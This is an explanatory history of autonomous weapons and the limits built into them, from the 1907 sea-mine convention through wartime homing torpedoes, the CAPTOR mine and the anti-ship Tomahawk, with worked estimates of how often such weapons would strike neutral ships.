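# Autonomous weapons and the limits built into them: a history from sea mines to the 2026 treaty talks

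## What a weapon needs when no operator is present

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human. The class includes land and sea mines, automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, and some loitering munitions, which are expendable armed aircraft that circle an area until they find a target or run out of time. None of these needs artificial intelligence, and a mine that explodes under a footstep can select its target with a spring.

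Autonomous weapons all leave a gap between the last human decision and the strike. With most other arms, an operator at the weapon or in live contact with it can see the situation during that gap and stop the attack. Without an operator, any restraint has to come from the weapon's design or from decisions people made before releasing it. Navies faced this problem with the sea mine, and governments were still arguing over it at the United Nations in November 2026.

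### What sets off the strike

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, sound, shape, speed, weight or radar emissions. The weapon applies force when the reading matches a stored pattern that represents the target, called the target signature (the ICRC's own term is "target profile"). The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, ICRC adviser Neil Davison says the strike is triggered not by the user but by the vehicle or the victim.

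Autonomous weapons differ from other unmanned weapons in how their targets are selected. A person steers a remotely piloted drone, watches what is in front of it, and can stop it. A missile programmed to fly to fixed coordinates hits the place a person selected, whoever is there at the time. An autonomous weapon works like a mousetrap. A person sets it and leaves, and it strikes whatever triggers it, even if that is not the intended target.

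A weapon can move from one of these groups to another in mid-flight. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) described drones as remotely piloted aircraft with a person in control of any weapons use at all times. That control depends on a radio or cable link, which Science for the People's *Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)*, an early account of remotely piloted vehicles, called critically important. If the link fails, the operator loses control and the aircraft does whatever its makers designed it to do in that event.

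In the autumn of 1987 the newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American association critical of military computing, carried a ladder of control for computerised weapons. Its author was a writer named Roth, and Stanford University's *History & Development of Autonomous Weapons*, a student project, preserves the outline:

- **Direct operator control.** A person in physical contact with the machine controls it.
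- **Teleoperator control.** A person still controls it, but from a distance, as with a remotely piloted aircraft.
- **Preprogrammed operation.** The machine carries out a fixed set of orders on its own.
- **Structured control.** The machine uses artificial vision or other sensors to respond, in a rudimentary way, to what is around it.

The Stanford students placed full autonomy just beyond the top rung. The ladder is a good guide to how much a machine does by itself but a poor guide to who picked the target, which matters most here. A missile that steers by comparing the ground below with a stored map belongs on the top rung because it responds to its sensors, but a person chose where it flies. The ICRC does not count such a missile as an autonomous weapon, because autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target already defined, is not enough to meet its definition. Its definition includes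 a simple pressure mine, which has no computer.

Autonomy is hardest to classify when people choose a group and the machine chooses targets within it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons said in September 2026 that the attacking personnel have chosen the targets if they have themselves determined the group, for instance one particular formation that they have identified. If they have named only a class of objects and the system determines which members to attack, the chair said, the weapon counts as autonomous. The chair added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The Pentagon's definition, which is policy for the American forces, is also based on selecting and engaging targets after activation.

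### The central argument

The case for putting limits inside a weapon rests on three premises, and the conclusion leaves more than one way out:

1. Armed forces must sometimes withhold force, even from something that their weapon is able to hit.
2. The facts that decide whether to withhold it may appear only after someone has released the weapon.
3. With an autonomous weapon, no human may then be present or in contact to notice those facts and stop the attack.
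4. So the weapon must carry the limit itself, or people must restrict its use beforehand so that the troublesome facts are unlikely to arise, or nobody should use it.

Hardly anyone disputes that force must sometimes be withheld. It is less settled how often the deciding facts emerge only after a weapon is activated, which depends on the target and the delay. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the states that belong to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike. In AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026), Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, points out that a fighter may also surrender or be wounded between activation and firing. A warship will almost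 never become a civilian vessel in the ten minutes that a missile takes to reach it, but a mine may stay in place for years, during which nearly everything around it can change.

The absence of an operator is also a matter of degree. A person with an off switch counts as an on-scene operator only if there is time to see a mistake coming and stop the weapon. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use, with mines the main exception, have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. But Gisel describes sailors who oversee a ship's missile defence without approving each shot, because the incoming missile is too fast. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classes a sentry gun as fully autonomous even though a commander can switch it off, because the gun selects and engages targets on its own once it is running.

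The conclusion's three options can be combined, and the law gives a reason for combining at least two. As the ICRC reads the law, humans have the duty to judge an attack, and they can fulfill it only before activation. They must therefore consider every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and time in which it is active, including changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC concedes that lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by such a weapon begins, but it places the start at activation because no human assesses anything after that.

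Nobody could carry out that assessment for a weapon free to roam for a month and strike anything that moves. The ICRC thinks it is possible only under strict constraints that reduce the number of possible outcomes. Built-in limits therefore only have to keep the possible strikes few enough, and similar enough, for a commander to judge in advance whether they are lawful. Evidence that limits can do this does not show that a weapon could judge lawfulness for itself at the moment of firing, which is a far more ambitious claim.

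### Limits inside the weapon and limits on its use

The popular image of a coded prohibition comes from the First Law in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A weapon could not function as a weapon if it obeyed this law, but American newspapers in the 1980s still referred to Asimov when they wrote about an armed sentry robot.

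A built-in constraint is a limit on what, where or when a weapon may attack that the weapon itself enforces after release, by mechanism or software. A limit on use is a restriction that people observe before release. Built-in constraints come in five kinds, and a limit on use can serve much the same purpose as each. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of constraint | The weapon enforces it | People enforce it before release |
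|---|---|---|
| Place | A loitering munition's software blocks any attack outside a box on the map | The crew launches only over waters closed to civilian traffic |
| Time | A clock unlocks a sentry gun only between midnight and four | Soldiers set up the gun only in a sector under night curfew |
| Type of target | A munition dives only on the emissions of one model of military radar | Planners send it only where no other radar operates |
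| Condition for firing | A ship's gun fires only at objects that approach faster than any airliner flies | The captain allows automatic mode only far from air routes |
| Ending the weapon's own danger | A land mine's battery runs out after thirty days | Engineers lay mines only behind a guarded fence |

A munition can end the danger it poses in three ways. It can self-destruct by exploding, self-neutralise by making itself inoperable, or self-deactivate when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out. A mine that self-neutralises or self-deactivates still leaves explosive in the ground.

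The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems later revised, called for limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. It did not settle who or what should enforce these limits, so a state could meet most of them with software, orders to its officers, or both. The draft was more specific about how to stop a weapon. It said states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it has a mechanism to destroy, neutralise or deactivate itself.

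The choice matters because the two kinds of limit fail differently. A built-in constraint still works if a tired officer forgets it, but it can fail if the sensor, the software or the numbers someone entered are wrong. An enemy can also attack it. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and other deception among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. A limit on use doesn't require a sophisticated sensor, but the people launching the weapon need accurate knowledge at the time and the discipline to act on it. Such a limit also can't protect a fishing boat that strays into the closed waters an hour later.

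Some rough arithmetic shows how the constraints work together. Suppose that one civilian ship crosses a weapon's search area every ten days on average, and that the target signature wrongly matches one civilian ship in twenty. The expected number of false triggers is the traffic rate times the active time times the error rate. For a weapon that searches for half an hour, that is 0.1 × 1/48 × 0.05, or about 0.0001. For a mine that stays live for thirty days it is 0.1 × 30 × 0.05, or 0.15, which is 1,440 times as high with the very same sensor. A smaller or emptier area lowers the traffic rate, a timer lowers the active time, and a stricter signature lowers the error rate. (The sum assumes that the error rate holds steady, which it won't if the enemy disguises its ships as merchantmen.)

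Militaries now rely heavily on limits on how autonomous weapons are used. The ICRC finds that they mostly use these weapons where civilians are absent or put up barriers to keep them out, and that many of the weapons stay fixed in one place. This record is evidence for remote locations, narrow targets and human supervision combined. It provides little evidence of how well the constraints inside the weapon would work alone in a town. A 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* summarises, likewise held that human control requires a combination of measures, including restrictions on the weapon's own parameters.

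### Which rules can a sensor test?

The limits that armed forces want a weapon to stay within come mainly from their own orders and from two rules of war, both of which an attack must satisfy. The rule of distinction allows armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

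Distinction is easier to turn into a measurable test, at least for some objects. Lawyers call a tank, a warship or a military radar a military objective by nature, meaning that its character makes it one. Such objects tend to have a shape, sound or signal that a sensor can detect. An engineer can, for example, write a test for whether an emission matches a particular radar, try it on recordings and count the errors. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, as the bus does when soldiers board it, and its shape does not reveal who is inside.

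Target signatures are even harder to define for people. A camera system might be trained to recognise a rifle, but police officers and hunters carry rifles too, and a wounded soldier may be lying next to one. The law protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight through wounds, sickness or surrender. The ICRC concludes that generalised signatures are difficult if not impossible to reconcile with distinction when the targets are human, because human behaviour in war is endlessly varied. It maintains that even for objects, the legal categories require judgements that no formula fully captures. A target signature is therefore a better substitute for distinction with some targets than with others, and works best for objects such as warships.

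Proportionality has no signature that a sensor could detect. Judging it means comparing the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit. A sensor might help estimate the harm, for example by counting people within the blast radius, but the advantage depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a radar may be worth a great deal the night before an air raid and almost nothing the night after, even though the radar's signal is the same on both nights. The rule prohibits "excessive" harm but doesn't define a ratio of harm to advantage that a programmer could write into the software.

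Gisel's example of a radar-seeking munition shows that a weapon can correctly identify a military target without assessing whether the attack is proportionate. The munition may dive on an enemy radar that stands on a structure civilians also use, because it detects the radar's signature but does not account for harm to people nearby. A commander who wants to respect proportionality with such a weapon has to make that assessment before launch, then choose an area and a time in which the result is unlikely to change.

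Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when its members may fire, and they are often stricter than the law. Some translate easily into software, such as an order not to fire across a certain river. An order to fire only on signs of hostile intent is hard to translate, and a weapon that is out of contact cannot follow an order to ask headquarters first. Rules of engagement also change at short notice. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition at eleven o'clock with two hours of fuel, and a ceasefire takes effect at noon. Unless somebody can still contact the munition, or has already set its timer to end the search by noon, it will keep searching for targets under the old orders for another hour.

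## Sea mines and homing torpedoes, 1907–1979

### A treaty about how to build a mine

In October 1907 the Second Hague Peace Conference adopted Hague Convention VIII on the automatic contact mine, an explosive charge in the water that goes off when a ship's hull strikes it. Nobody is at the mine when this happens, so the convention sets conditions for the mine as well as for the officers who lay it. Article 1, as published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss their target.

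All three duties concern how the weapons are built. The clause on unanchored mines permits them only if they are "so constructed" as to become harmless in time. An officer cannot correct a badly built mine after it is laid, because its cable may break in a storm with nobody near. Whether a state complies depends on how its mines were built, perhaps years earlier. In Article 6, powers that did not yet own "perfected mines" therefore promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible, though the article sets no date.

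Engineers could meet these duties with simple parts. A spring can break the firing circuit once the mooring cable stops pulling against it, and a plug that dissolves in salt water can flood and sink a drifting mine within the hour. Mechanisms like these respond only to the state of the mine and need to detect nothing about the ship. The convention also leaves the method open, so a mine may self-destruct, self-neutralise or self-deactivate. (States faced the same choice decades later, when they wrote self-destruct duties for land mines.)

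The delegates met two years after the Russo-Japanese War, in which both navies had laid mines around Port Arthur and loose ones had gone on sinking neutral vessels. The governments wrote the built-in constraint into the law of war as a second-best to a ban. In the preamble they concede that "the existing position of affairs makes it impossible to forbid" these mines, and they give the security of peaceful navigation as their reason for regulating them instead.

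The convention also left a large gap, because Article 1 does not limit how long a mine may stay armed while it remains on its cable. Such a mine can blow up a merchant ship as easily as a warship, even ten years after it was laid. The convention relies on people to reduce that danger. Article 2 forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", but a government can get round this by claiming a second purpose. Article 3 requires every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. Belligerents must do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. When the war ends, each power must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

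States' compliance with the convention is hard to judge because they were hardly ever strictly bound by it. According to the legal study *Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, it has not been strictly applicable in any war since 1907. One obstacle is Article 7, which makes the rules apply only if every belligerent is a party. Bulgaria signed in 1907, but the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, shows no ratification. Once Bulgaria joined the First World War in 1915, its not being a party was enough by itself to release the other belligerents from the rules.

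The convention's rules on mines cover only those that explode on contact, but by the Second World War navies had "influence" mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or sound from a distance. A British naval report of June 1944, U-boat Archive's *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, lists four types of mine that German submarines laid, all of them influence mines. The legal study still concludes that the convention shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept through their practice, though it finds little relevant practice since 1945. This is evidence that states accepted the principle, but poor evidence that their mines became harmless on time.

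### How a torpedo steers towards noise

The rule about missed torpedoes suited a weapon that ran on a set course until it hit something or its power gave out. By 1943 the German and American navies both had torpedoes that could turn towards a target on their own. The American Mark 24, nicknamed Fido, was a small electric torpedo that aircraft dropped on submerged submarines. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, from a history of American torpedoes, describes how it homed:

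1. Four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, sat around the middle of the torpedo, on its left, right, upper and lower sides. The torpedo's own body blocked sound, so the hydrophone on the right picked up little from a submarine on the left.
2. A circuit amplified the left and right signals and subtracted one from the other.
3. The difference drove the rudder motor, which turned the torpedo towards the louder side. When the two signals matched, the torpedo was pointing at the source.
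4. A second circuit did the same with the upper and lower hydrophones, so that the torpedo could also climb or dive towards the sound.

The torpedo kept to a fixed depth until it detected a strong enough sound, then homed in on it. This kind of homing is called passive because the weapon sends out no sound. It needs no computer and no stored data on ships. Two teams, at Bell Laboratories and Harvard, had working prototypes within a year of the navy's request.

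The hydrophones mainly picked up cavitation, the noise of bubbles forming and collapsing around a turning propeller. British and German propellers both cavitate, and the circuit only compared loudness on two sides, so it could not tell them apart. Designers could tune a torpedo to a band of frequencies, as the Germans did with their T5. NavWeaps, an online reference on naval weapons, gives the T5's design frequency as about 24.5 kilohertz, to match the propellers of a convoy escort at 10 to 18 knots. A tuned torpedo could still home on any vessel that made noise in its band, including the one that fired it.

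Later torpedoes used active homing, in which the weapon sends out a pulse of sound and steers towards the echo. The surface, the seabed and the water itself also return echoes, so engineers had to make the receiver ignore them. On the experimental American Mark 22, they shut the receiver off for 40 milliseconds after each pulse and then gradually raised its sensitivity. This filtered out echoes that did not come from vessels, but an echo from a friendly hull would still pass.

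### The Mark 24's depth ceiling

The designers of the Mark 24 torpedo used depth to protect Allied ships, rather than trying to make the weapon recognise them. Allied escorts and merchantmen stayed on the surface, above the submerged U-boats it was meant to hit, and a pressure gauge could measure the torpedo's depth. If the torpedo rose above a preset ceiling, its depth control took over again from the sound control and kept it down.

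The Naval Submarine League puts the Mark 24's ceiling at about 40 feet, while WW2DB's *Mark 24 file photo*, a caption in a database on the Second World War, gives 30 feet. The League's account is longer and more technical, so it is probably the better guide, although settings may have varied. At either depth the torpedo would pass well below a small escort, but the difference would matter under a loaded freighter or an aircraft carrier, whose keel might lie 25 or 30 feet down.

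The constraint prevented the torpedo from attacking surfaced submarines, which were lawful targets, so aircrews had to use other weapons against them. It also did not protect a friendly submarine at 100 feet, which the torpedo's instruments could not distinguish from a German one.

The Allies did not rely completely on the built-in depth ceiling. They also limited the torpedo's use to guard against the same danger. According to the Naval Submarine League, their aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes when working with surface ships that were hunting submarines. There was some reason for this caution, since a homing torpedo chased HMS Biter, a British escort carrier, and sailors made a rhyme of it, "Biter bitten by Fido." The League mentions no damage. The ceiling could have been working during the chase if it only held the torpedo down while the left and right hydrophones kept steering it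 after the ship.

Testing was thorough for a wartime project. Bell Laboratories made 192 runs in the water between April and October 1942, and Harvard made about as many. The Mark 24 had its first success on 14 May 1943, when an American patrol aircraft used it to sink U-640. The weapon went on to sink 37 submarines, about 15 per cent of all those sunk by aircraft on escort or anti-submarine duty from that date to the end of the war.

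Engineers soon reversed the depth limit for the Mark 27, which the navy nicknamed Cutie. It was a lightly modified Mark 24 that submarines fired at enemy escorts. Because the friendly submarine was now below its targets, the designers replaced the ceiling switch with a floor switch, which stopped the torpedo from homing on anything deep. American submarines fired 106 of them at escorts and scored 33 hits, which sank 24 ships and damaged nine.

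Whether these torpedoes were autonomous weapons depends on how much weight one gives to the aircrew's choice of target. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, classes the Mark 24 as a "fire-and-forget" munition, which homes by itself on a target a person has selected, in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. The classification fits the usual attack, in which a crew had a particular submarine in mind. But nothing inside the torpedo tied it to that submarine, and it would have homed on another one that was nearer and louder.

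### The T5 and the submarine that fired it

Germany's T5 torpedo, which the British called the Gnat, could home in on the propellers of the submarine that fired it. The Mark 24 did not pose this risk to the aircraft that dropped it, because an aircraft makes no propeller noise underwater.

The German solution was a safe run, in which the torpedo travelled straight for the first 400 metres before the acoustic steering took over. WW2DB describes this as a safeguard for the submarine that fired it. British intelligence in June 1944 thought the distance was "probably" about 700 yards (640 metres). The 400-metre figure is preferable because the British were still working out the weapon's design and, in the same report, could not determine whether the T5 had a self-destruct device.

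The encyclopedia entry *G7es torpedo* gives 450 metres as a reasonable range at which the T5 could detect a ship moving at 15 knots, so a vessel that loud would still have been within range when the safe run ended and the homing started. The American wartime study in ibiblio's *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* found that a ship at 7 knots is so much quieter that the homing range shrinks to about a fifth, which here would be 90 metres. These figures are for surface ships, and a U-boat may have sounded different, but they suggest that the safe run protected a slow, quiet boat much better than one running fast on the surface.

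The torpedo was also heading away from the submarine at that point, with its hydrophones facing forward. It could endanger the submarine if it circled back. British intelligence believed that crews could set it to circle after the safe run until a target approached, and it could keep going for up to 15 minutes.

German commanders therefore added orders for the crew. After firing, a U-boat was to dive to 60 metres and stop its engines. This silenced the boat and put it far below the torpedo, which the British thought ran at about 15 feet against escorts. The crew had little time, since a torpedo at 24 knots covers 400 metres in 32 seconds. U-boat Archive's *Current Order No. 63 of November 43* (1943) requires the officer of the watch to order a crash dive after firing if the captain is not on the bridge. It also forbids firing at any U-boat "unless definitely identified as the enemy". A person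 had to make that identification before launch because the torpedo could not.

The evidence that T5s sank the boats that fired them is thin. Histories most often mention U-972, which disappeared in the North Atlantic in the winter of 1943–44 with everyone aboard. Nobody has found the wreck, and Allied warships are another possible cause. U-862 is better evidence of the danger, although it survived. A torpedo it had fired circled back and forced it to crash-dive. Divers who explored the wreck of U-869 off the American coast also considered a circling torpedo, largely because the damage looked right and they knew of no recorded attack that would explain it, so their theory depends on how reliable the records are.

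The U-boat command's own log, U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1943), lists "1 U-boat" among the vessels that T5s had sunk by 1 December 1943, but does not give its nationality. The vessel cannot be U-972, which appears in the same day's list of boats at sea. It may have been an Allied submarine, or the entry may be a mistake.

That log, which lists 40 hits from 71 torpedoes, or 56 per cent, may well contain mistakes. After the T5's first big battle, in September 1943, German commanders claimed to have sunk 12 escorts, but the true number was three. Over the whole war, crews fired about 650 T5s and sank 77 ships, a rate of about 12 per cent. The order to dive, which protected crews from their own torpedoes, probably contributed to the exaggeration, because a crew sitting silently at 60 metres could hear an explosion but could not see what had exploded. The British listed several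 things that might set off a T5 without a hit, including rough seas, a ship's wake and a nearby depth charge.

The Allies meanwhile exploited the T5's reliance on noise. By the end of 1943, their escorts could tow noisemakers about 200 yards behind them. These were metal bars or pipes that the rushing water banged together. One British model was 20 decibels louder than a ship, or ten times the sound pressure. If sound pressure falls in proportion to distance, as the American study assumes, the ship and the decoy are equally loud to a torpedo only when it is ten times as far from the decoy as from the ship. On the straight line between the two, that point is 200 ÷ 11, or about 18 yards, from the ship's propellers, and anywhere farther back the decoy is louder.

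This sum is a simplification because it treats the hydrophones as equally sensitive in all directions. The British suspected that the T5 picked up little sound from behind. It might then run past a decoy, stop detecting it and home on the ship ahead, so they wanted two decoys side by side. Even so, the torpedo could steer toward a few pieces of banging metal as it would toward a warship.

### CAPTOR and the empty deep

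In 1979 the US Navy introduced CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", which combined the mine and the homing torpedo. It was anchored to the ocean floor in deep water. When its upward-looking sonar detected what it classified as a hostile submarine, the capsule released a torpedo that homed on the target. The navy meant it for use against Soviet submarines in a major war. Nobody chose the individual target, so CAPTOR, unlike the Mark 24, is a clear case of an autonomous weapon. Work calls it a "static search weapon".

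According to Work, CAPTOR's classifier ignored surface ships and searched for a particular type of acoustic signature. This test was narrower than the T5's, which any loud enough propeller could meet, and it let merchant ships pass overhead while the mine stayed live. A contact mine of 1907 could detect only that something had struck it.

Work judges that the risk of CAPTOR hitting the wrong thing was "extremely low" because there were no civilian objects underwater, the mine did not target surface ships, and friendly and allied submarines would know where the minefields were and stay away. Only the second reason describes the mine itself. The first describes the deep ocean, and was very nearly true in 1979, apart from a few research submersibles. The third depended on people passing on the right chart and crews navigating by it. CAPTOR never fired in war, so the estimate was not tested in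 combat.

The sound pattern picked up by a hydrophone may reveal how a submarine was built, but not which country operates it. India, for example, operated Soviet-built submarines in the 1970s and would have been neutral in many possible wars between the United States and the Soviet Union. Work's point about the absence of civilians does not cover neutral submarines, because they are not civilian objects. A neutral government also might not have received the chart.

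The mine also could not detect whether there was a war, because a Soviet submarine sounds the same before, during and after one. People had to decide when to activate the mine, and their judgement had to stay right for as long as it remained active. A T5 torpedo was active for a quarter of an hour, but a mine could be active for far longer, which is why the 1907 convention had tried to make belligerents limit the life of anchored mines and clear them when peace came. The convention's wording does not strictly cover a mine like CAPTOR, which did not need contact to trigger it.

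### Why crude limits worked under the sea

None of these weapons had any understanding of whom it was allowed to attack. The Mark 24's ceiling still worked reasonably well, and CAPTOR's filter plausibly would have, but the T5's crews almost immediately had to add a second precaution to its safe run. Sensor quality explains little of this, because the Mark 24 and the T5 steered by much the same principle. The difference was how many things nearby could pass for a target. Below 40 feet in the Atlantic in 1943, with no Allied submarine in the area, a propeller almost certainly belonged to a U-boat. A T5 always had at least one other propeller nearby, that of the U-boat that had fired it.

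A short active time did not make up for having a wrong target within reach. The T5 ran for only minutes, but it began every run with the submarine that had fired it a few hundred metres behind. CAPTOR could stay active for a long time because wrong targets hardly ever came within its reach.

A crude constraint can therefore be enough where few things resemble the target, but people often also had to make sure no friendly vessels were nearby. Allied aircraft held back their torpedoes when escorts were near, and American planners would have had to route friendly submarines around the minefields, so the successes never depended on the built-in constraint alone. The measurement also has to be hard to fake. An enemy can imitate propeller noise with scrap metal, but cannot easily make a surface ship sit at a depth of 100 feet.

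Missiles that fly over the horizon to search for ships have to find them on the surface, where warships share the water with tankers, ferries and fishing boats. A pressure gauge cannot distinguish warships from these other vessels.

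## Missiles that search for their own targets: the anti-ship Tomahawk and Harpy

### A missile sent to where a ship might be

In March 1983 the US Navy declared its first Tomahawk cruise missiles ready for service. One version, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), could reach a warship 250 nautical miles away, well beyond the horizon that limits a ship's own radar. A target that far away can travel several miles while the missile is in the air, so the crew could aim only at the area where they expected the ship to be, and the missile had to find it without their help.

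Engineers adapted the TASM's radar seeker from Harpoon, an anti-ship missile with a shorter range. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles, and Hatch, Luber and Walker, in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, between them describe how an attack worked:

1. Before launch, the ship's weapons control system combined reports of the target's position, selected a search pattern and computed the probability of success.
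2. The missile flew in the general direction of the target.
3. Some distance short of the expected position, it began to weave from side to side. A passive receiver picked up radar emissions from enemy ships, while the missile's own radar sent out pulses and detected the echoes.
4. Once the radar had locked on to a ship, the missile flew at it just above the waves. It could climb briefly to get a better fix, or turn to strike from an unexpected side.

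Work calls the TASM a "bounded search weapon" because people fixed the area it could search, whereas the CAPTOR mine waited in one place. He says American autonomous weapons also compared whatever they found with a library of approved targets and did not attack anything outside it. But one of his examples of an approved class is "ships", and a library that broad would not stop a missile from attacking a tanker.

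### Counting the neutral ships

According to Work, the TASM's search pattern covered the area that the target could have reached at full speed since launch. Suppose the missile flies for 30 minutes and the target can make 30 knots. The target could then be up to 15 nautical miles from its launch-time position in any direction, so the search area is a circle of π × 15², or about 707 square nautical miles. If there is one neutral ship per 200 square nautical miles, the circle contains 3.5 of them on average. If they are scattered at random, the chance that it contains none is e^−3.5, or about 3 per cent.

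The circle's area grows with the square of the time since the last report of the target's position. If that report was already 15 minutes old at launch, the radius is 22.5 nautical miles and the circle contains about eight neutral ships.

A TASM could not have searched even the whole smaller circle. At 880 kilometres an hour, a 30-minute flight covers about 238 of the missile's 250 nautical miles of range. A missile that turned on its radar at the near edge of the circle would have had about 27 nautical miles left to fly. *An analytical high value target acquisition model* (Becker 1986), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses a radar strip six nautical miles wide for a generic anti-ship missile. At that width, the TASM would sweep about 160 square nautical miles, less than a quarter of the circle. It would probably miss its target, and would pass 0.8 neutral ships on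 average.

Whether it attacks one of them depends on how well the seeker tells ships apart. In Becker's model, the missile processes the ships it detects from near to far and attacks the first one it accepts. Let λ be the number of wrong ships per square nautical mile, W the width of the strip, and p the chance that the seeker accepts a wrong ship. The chance that the missile flies a distance y without accepting a wrong ship is then

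e^(−λWpy)

In the example, λ is 1/200, W is 6 and y is 27, so the exponent is −0.81p. A seeker that accepts 97 per cent of wrong ships would attack a neutral ship in 54 per cent of sweeps, provided no warship turns up first. At 40 per cent, Becker's value for a more discriminating seeker, the figure is still 28 per cent. Engineers would have to cut false acceptances to 5 per cent to bring it down to 4. (Becker was modelling the escorts around an aircraft carrier. He conceded that his assumption of randomly scattered ships might seem better suited to merchant shipping in a sea lane.)

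### What each limit costs in missed targets

Planners can reduce the number of neutral ships at risk, but each method lets some warships escape. The figures below start from the 3.5 neutral ships in the 707-square-mile circle and apply one limit at a time. The error rate and the traffic levels are assumptions.

| Limit set before launch | Neutral ships still at risk | Warships that escape |
|---|---|---|
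| Fly for no more than 15 minutes | 0.9 | Any more than about 120 nautical miles away |
| Assume a top speed of 20 knots | 1.6 | Fast ships that have gone beyond the smaller circle |
| Search only within 30 degrees of the target's last course | 0.6 | Ships that turned after the last report |
| Attack only a ship whose radar matches a listed warship's, with one neutral in twenty matching by mistake | 0.2 | Ships that have turned their radars off |
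| Fire only where traffic is a tenth as dense | 0.35 | All those near a shipping lane |

Matching the radar looks best on these numbers, but an enemy crew can defeat it by turning its radar off. A crew that expects an attack has good reason to do this, though it then sees much less of its surroundings. The limit on traffic depends on a recent count of the ships in the area, which is hard to get for sea over the horizon.

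Becker's thesis quantifies a similar trade-off, using the example of a carrier with eight escorts scattered within 12 nautical miles. The planner sets the "range gate", the stretch of sea in which the seeker will consider a target. A long gate includes more escorts on the near side of the carrier, and the missile may home in on any of them, but a short gate may exclude the carrier.

The best setting depends on how well the planner knows the carrier's position, but even the best setting cannot make up for poor information. With a standard error of 1.5 nautical miles, the best gate is 8 nautical miles long, and a single missile that has survived the area defences finds the carrier about 79 per cent of the time. With an error of 9 nautical miles, the best gate is 17 nautical miles long, and the missile finds the carrier about 11 per cent of the time. Each percentage is the product of two of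 Becker's figures, the chance that the carrier is in the search area and the chance that the missile then picks it.

A planner who fires more missiles has less reason to be selective. If four missiles get through, only one has to find the carrier, so the best gate becomes longer. With a position error of 3 nautical miles and the carrier in the search area, the expected number of missiles that home on escorts in front of it rises from 0.19 to 0.95. That may be acceptable to an admiral because the escorts are also enemy warships, but in a shipping lane the same reasoning would put more neutral ships in danger.

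### Why the navy gave up the TASM

Doubts about the missile began before production. *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that the need for the TASM had never received official approval and that the threat was relatively low. GAO also reported that the navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978 had found its ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon "seriously limited", with ship identification especially weak. To target ships at that range, the navy's ships and submarines had to combine their own sensors with remote ones or call on scarce aircraft.

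Hatch and colleagues are more positive. They describe Project Outlaw Shark, in which the navy simulated launches in the Mediterranean with a ground station in Naples, a surface ship and a submarine. They argue that it showed reports from many sources could guide a missile to a target hundreds of miles away. Hatch and both colleagues had worked at the laboratory that helped run the trials, so they were not neutral judges. But both accounts may be right, because an exercise with specialists on hand can succeed while most of the fleet is still ill-equipped.

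According to Naval Gazing (2020), a hobbyist's blog and a weak source, 17 of the 139 missiles fired in a 1980s simulation hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships. The remaining 61 apparently hit nothing. The navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the original target, but only 12 per cent did.

The 53 hits on other enemy ships were disappointing militarily, but under the rule of distinction most would have been lawful if those ships were warships. The eight hits on neutral ships were about a tenth of the total. That share could have been higher or lower with a different traffic density in the simulation, so we can infer little from it about any real sea.

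The navy removed the last TASMs from its warships in 1994, according to CSIS, an American think tank. Naval Gazing attributes this to dissatisfaction with the missile and the end of the Cold War, which left the navy without its main reason for attacking distant fleets. About 200 missiles went into storage. Lewis reported for FlightGlobal that, after the Kosovo war of 1999, the navy planned to convert them to help restore its stock of Tomahawks.

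The navy never fired a TASM in combat, so nobody knows how well its limits would have worked. The main complaint about the missile was that it would miss the ship it was sent to hit, so its withdrawal is poor evidence that the navy found the danger to neutral ships unacceptable.

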